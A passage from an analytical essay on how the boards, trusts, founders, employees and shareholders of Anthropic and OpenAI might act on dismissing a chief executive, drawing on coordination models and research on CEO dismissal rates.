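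The formal powers of Anthropic's employees may matter more than a threat to leave. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they might reverse a chief executive's dismissal without shutting the company down. They would probably do this by changing the trust or its power over the board, since the directors normally choose the chief executive. As few as four of the seven founders could be enough, but the employees would still have to agree.

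A chief executive dismissed at Anthropic could return in two ways. A walkout could persuade the directors or trustees to reverse the decision, or a vote could take away the trustees' power. The trustees would have to consider both possibilities before acting, which could deter them from removing a popular chief executive. Employees at either company would probably influence the outcome if most of them took the same side, but it is much less certain that they would win.

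Anthropic's founders might also disagree among themselves. If most of them supported the dismissal, employees could not count on the special share to help the chief executive, and some of the people best able to organise a walkout would be on the other side. At Market Basket, a relative's change of sides affected control of the company as much as anything the employees did, and a split among Anthropic's founders could be equally important.

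Employees' influence may also decline if AI systems take over more of their work. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he considers the timing extremely uncertain. A walkout would do less harm to a company that needs fewer researchers, but the people who operate and secure its computers might still be able to halt its work.

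### Shareholders and the share price

Unlike shareholders of ordinary companies, Anthropic's public shareholders cannot replace directors who keep a failing chief executive. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote. A falling share price would therefore put pressure on the board mainly by reducing employees' wealth and making it more expensive to raise money.

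A public share price could help directors guess each other's doubts, as public bad news does in the coordination models. Anthropic now has one, while OpenAI is still private and has only occasional valuations. All else being equal, Anthropic's directors should find it easier than OpenAI's to agree that the chief executive is failing commercially.

A safety failure may be different. Directors could learn that managers had hidden a dangerous test result while the share price kept rising because customers liked the company's products. Without public bad news, each director would be less sure of the others' support, and good financial results might discourage the critics. The coordination models therefore predict that boards will respond more slowly to hidden safety problems than to equally serious commercial ones.

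This prediction deserves moderate confidence for directors who have not spoken to one another. It is weaker where committee members receive the same evidence and discuss it regularly, as they do on the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Liddell and Narasimhan sit on a similar committee of Anthropic's board. Members of such a committee can learn that they share a concern long before the public hears of it. OpenAI's committee can also stop a release without dismissing anyone. This gives its members a less drastic way to act, but it might also let them put off deciding who should run the company.

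### Why the comparison with ordinary companies is limited

Most of the research covers hundreds of companies in many industries. These companies usually have a larger board than Anthropic's and shareholders who elect all the directors. Dismissals in these samples typically followed poor financial results. Directors of AI companies may weigh profit, public safety and the distribution of power, and can reasonably disagree about which matters most. If they disagree about the goal as well as about the chief executive, sharing what they know will not resolve the disagreement.

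The legal duties differ too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's legal form lets directors pursue a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, along with those of investors. Directors could cite the public benefit to justify either dismissing a commercially successful chief executive or keeping one through heavy losses, so it does not make dismissal more likely in general.

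Nobody will be able to check these predictions soon. If each company faced the 3.2% yearly rate that Jenter and Lewellen found under Parrino's rule, the chance of at least one dismissal at the two companies over the next five years would be about 28%. That rate may be wrong for AI companies, but even a rate several times higher would produce only a few dismissals.

Reuters reports that if Anthropic's founders' share lapses, its directors will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders who wanted to reverse a dismissal by electing new directors would then have to wait longer for enough seats to come up. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. A future chief executive might have no founder's vote and no relative on the board, and the directors might know that person far less well than they know the founders. Ordinary research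 on dismissals would then fit Anthropic better than it does today.
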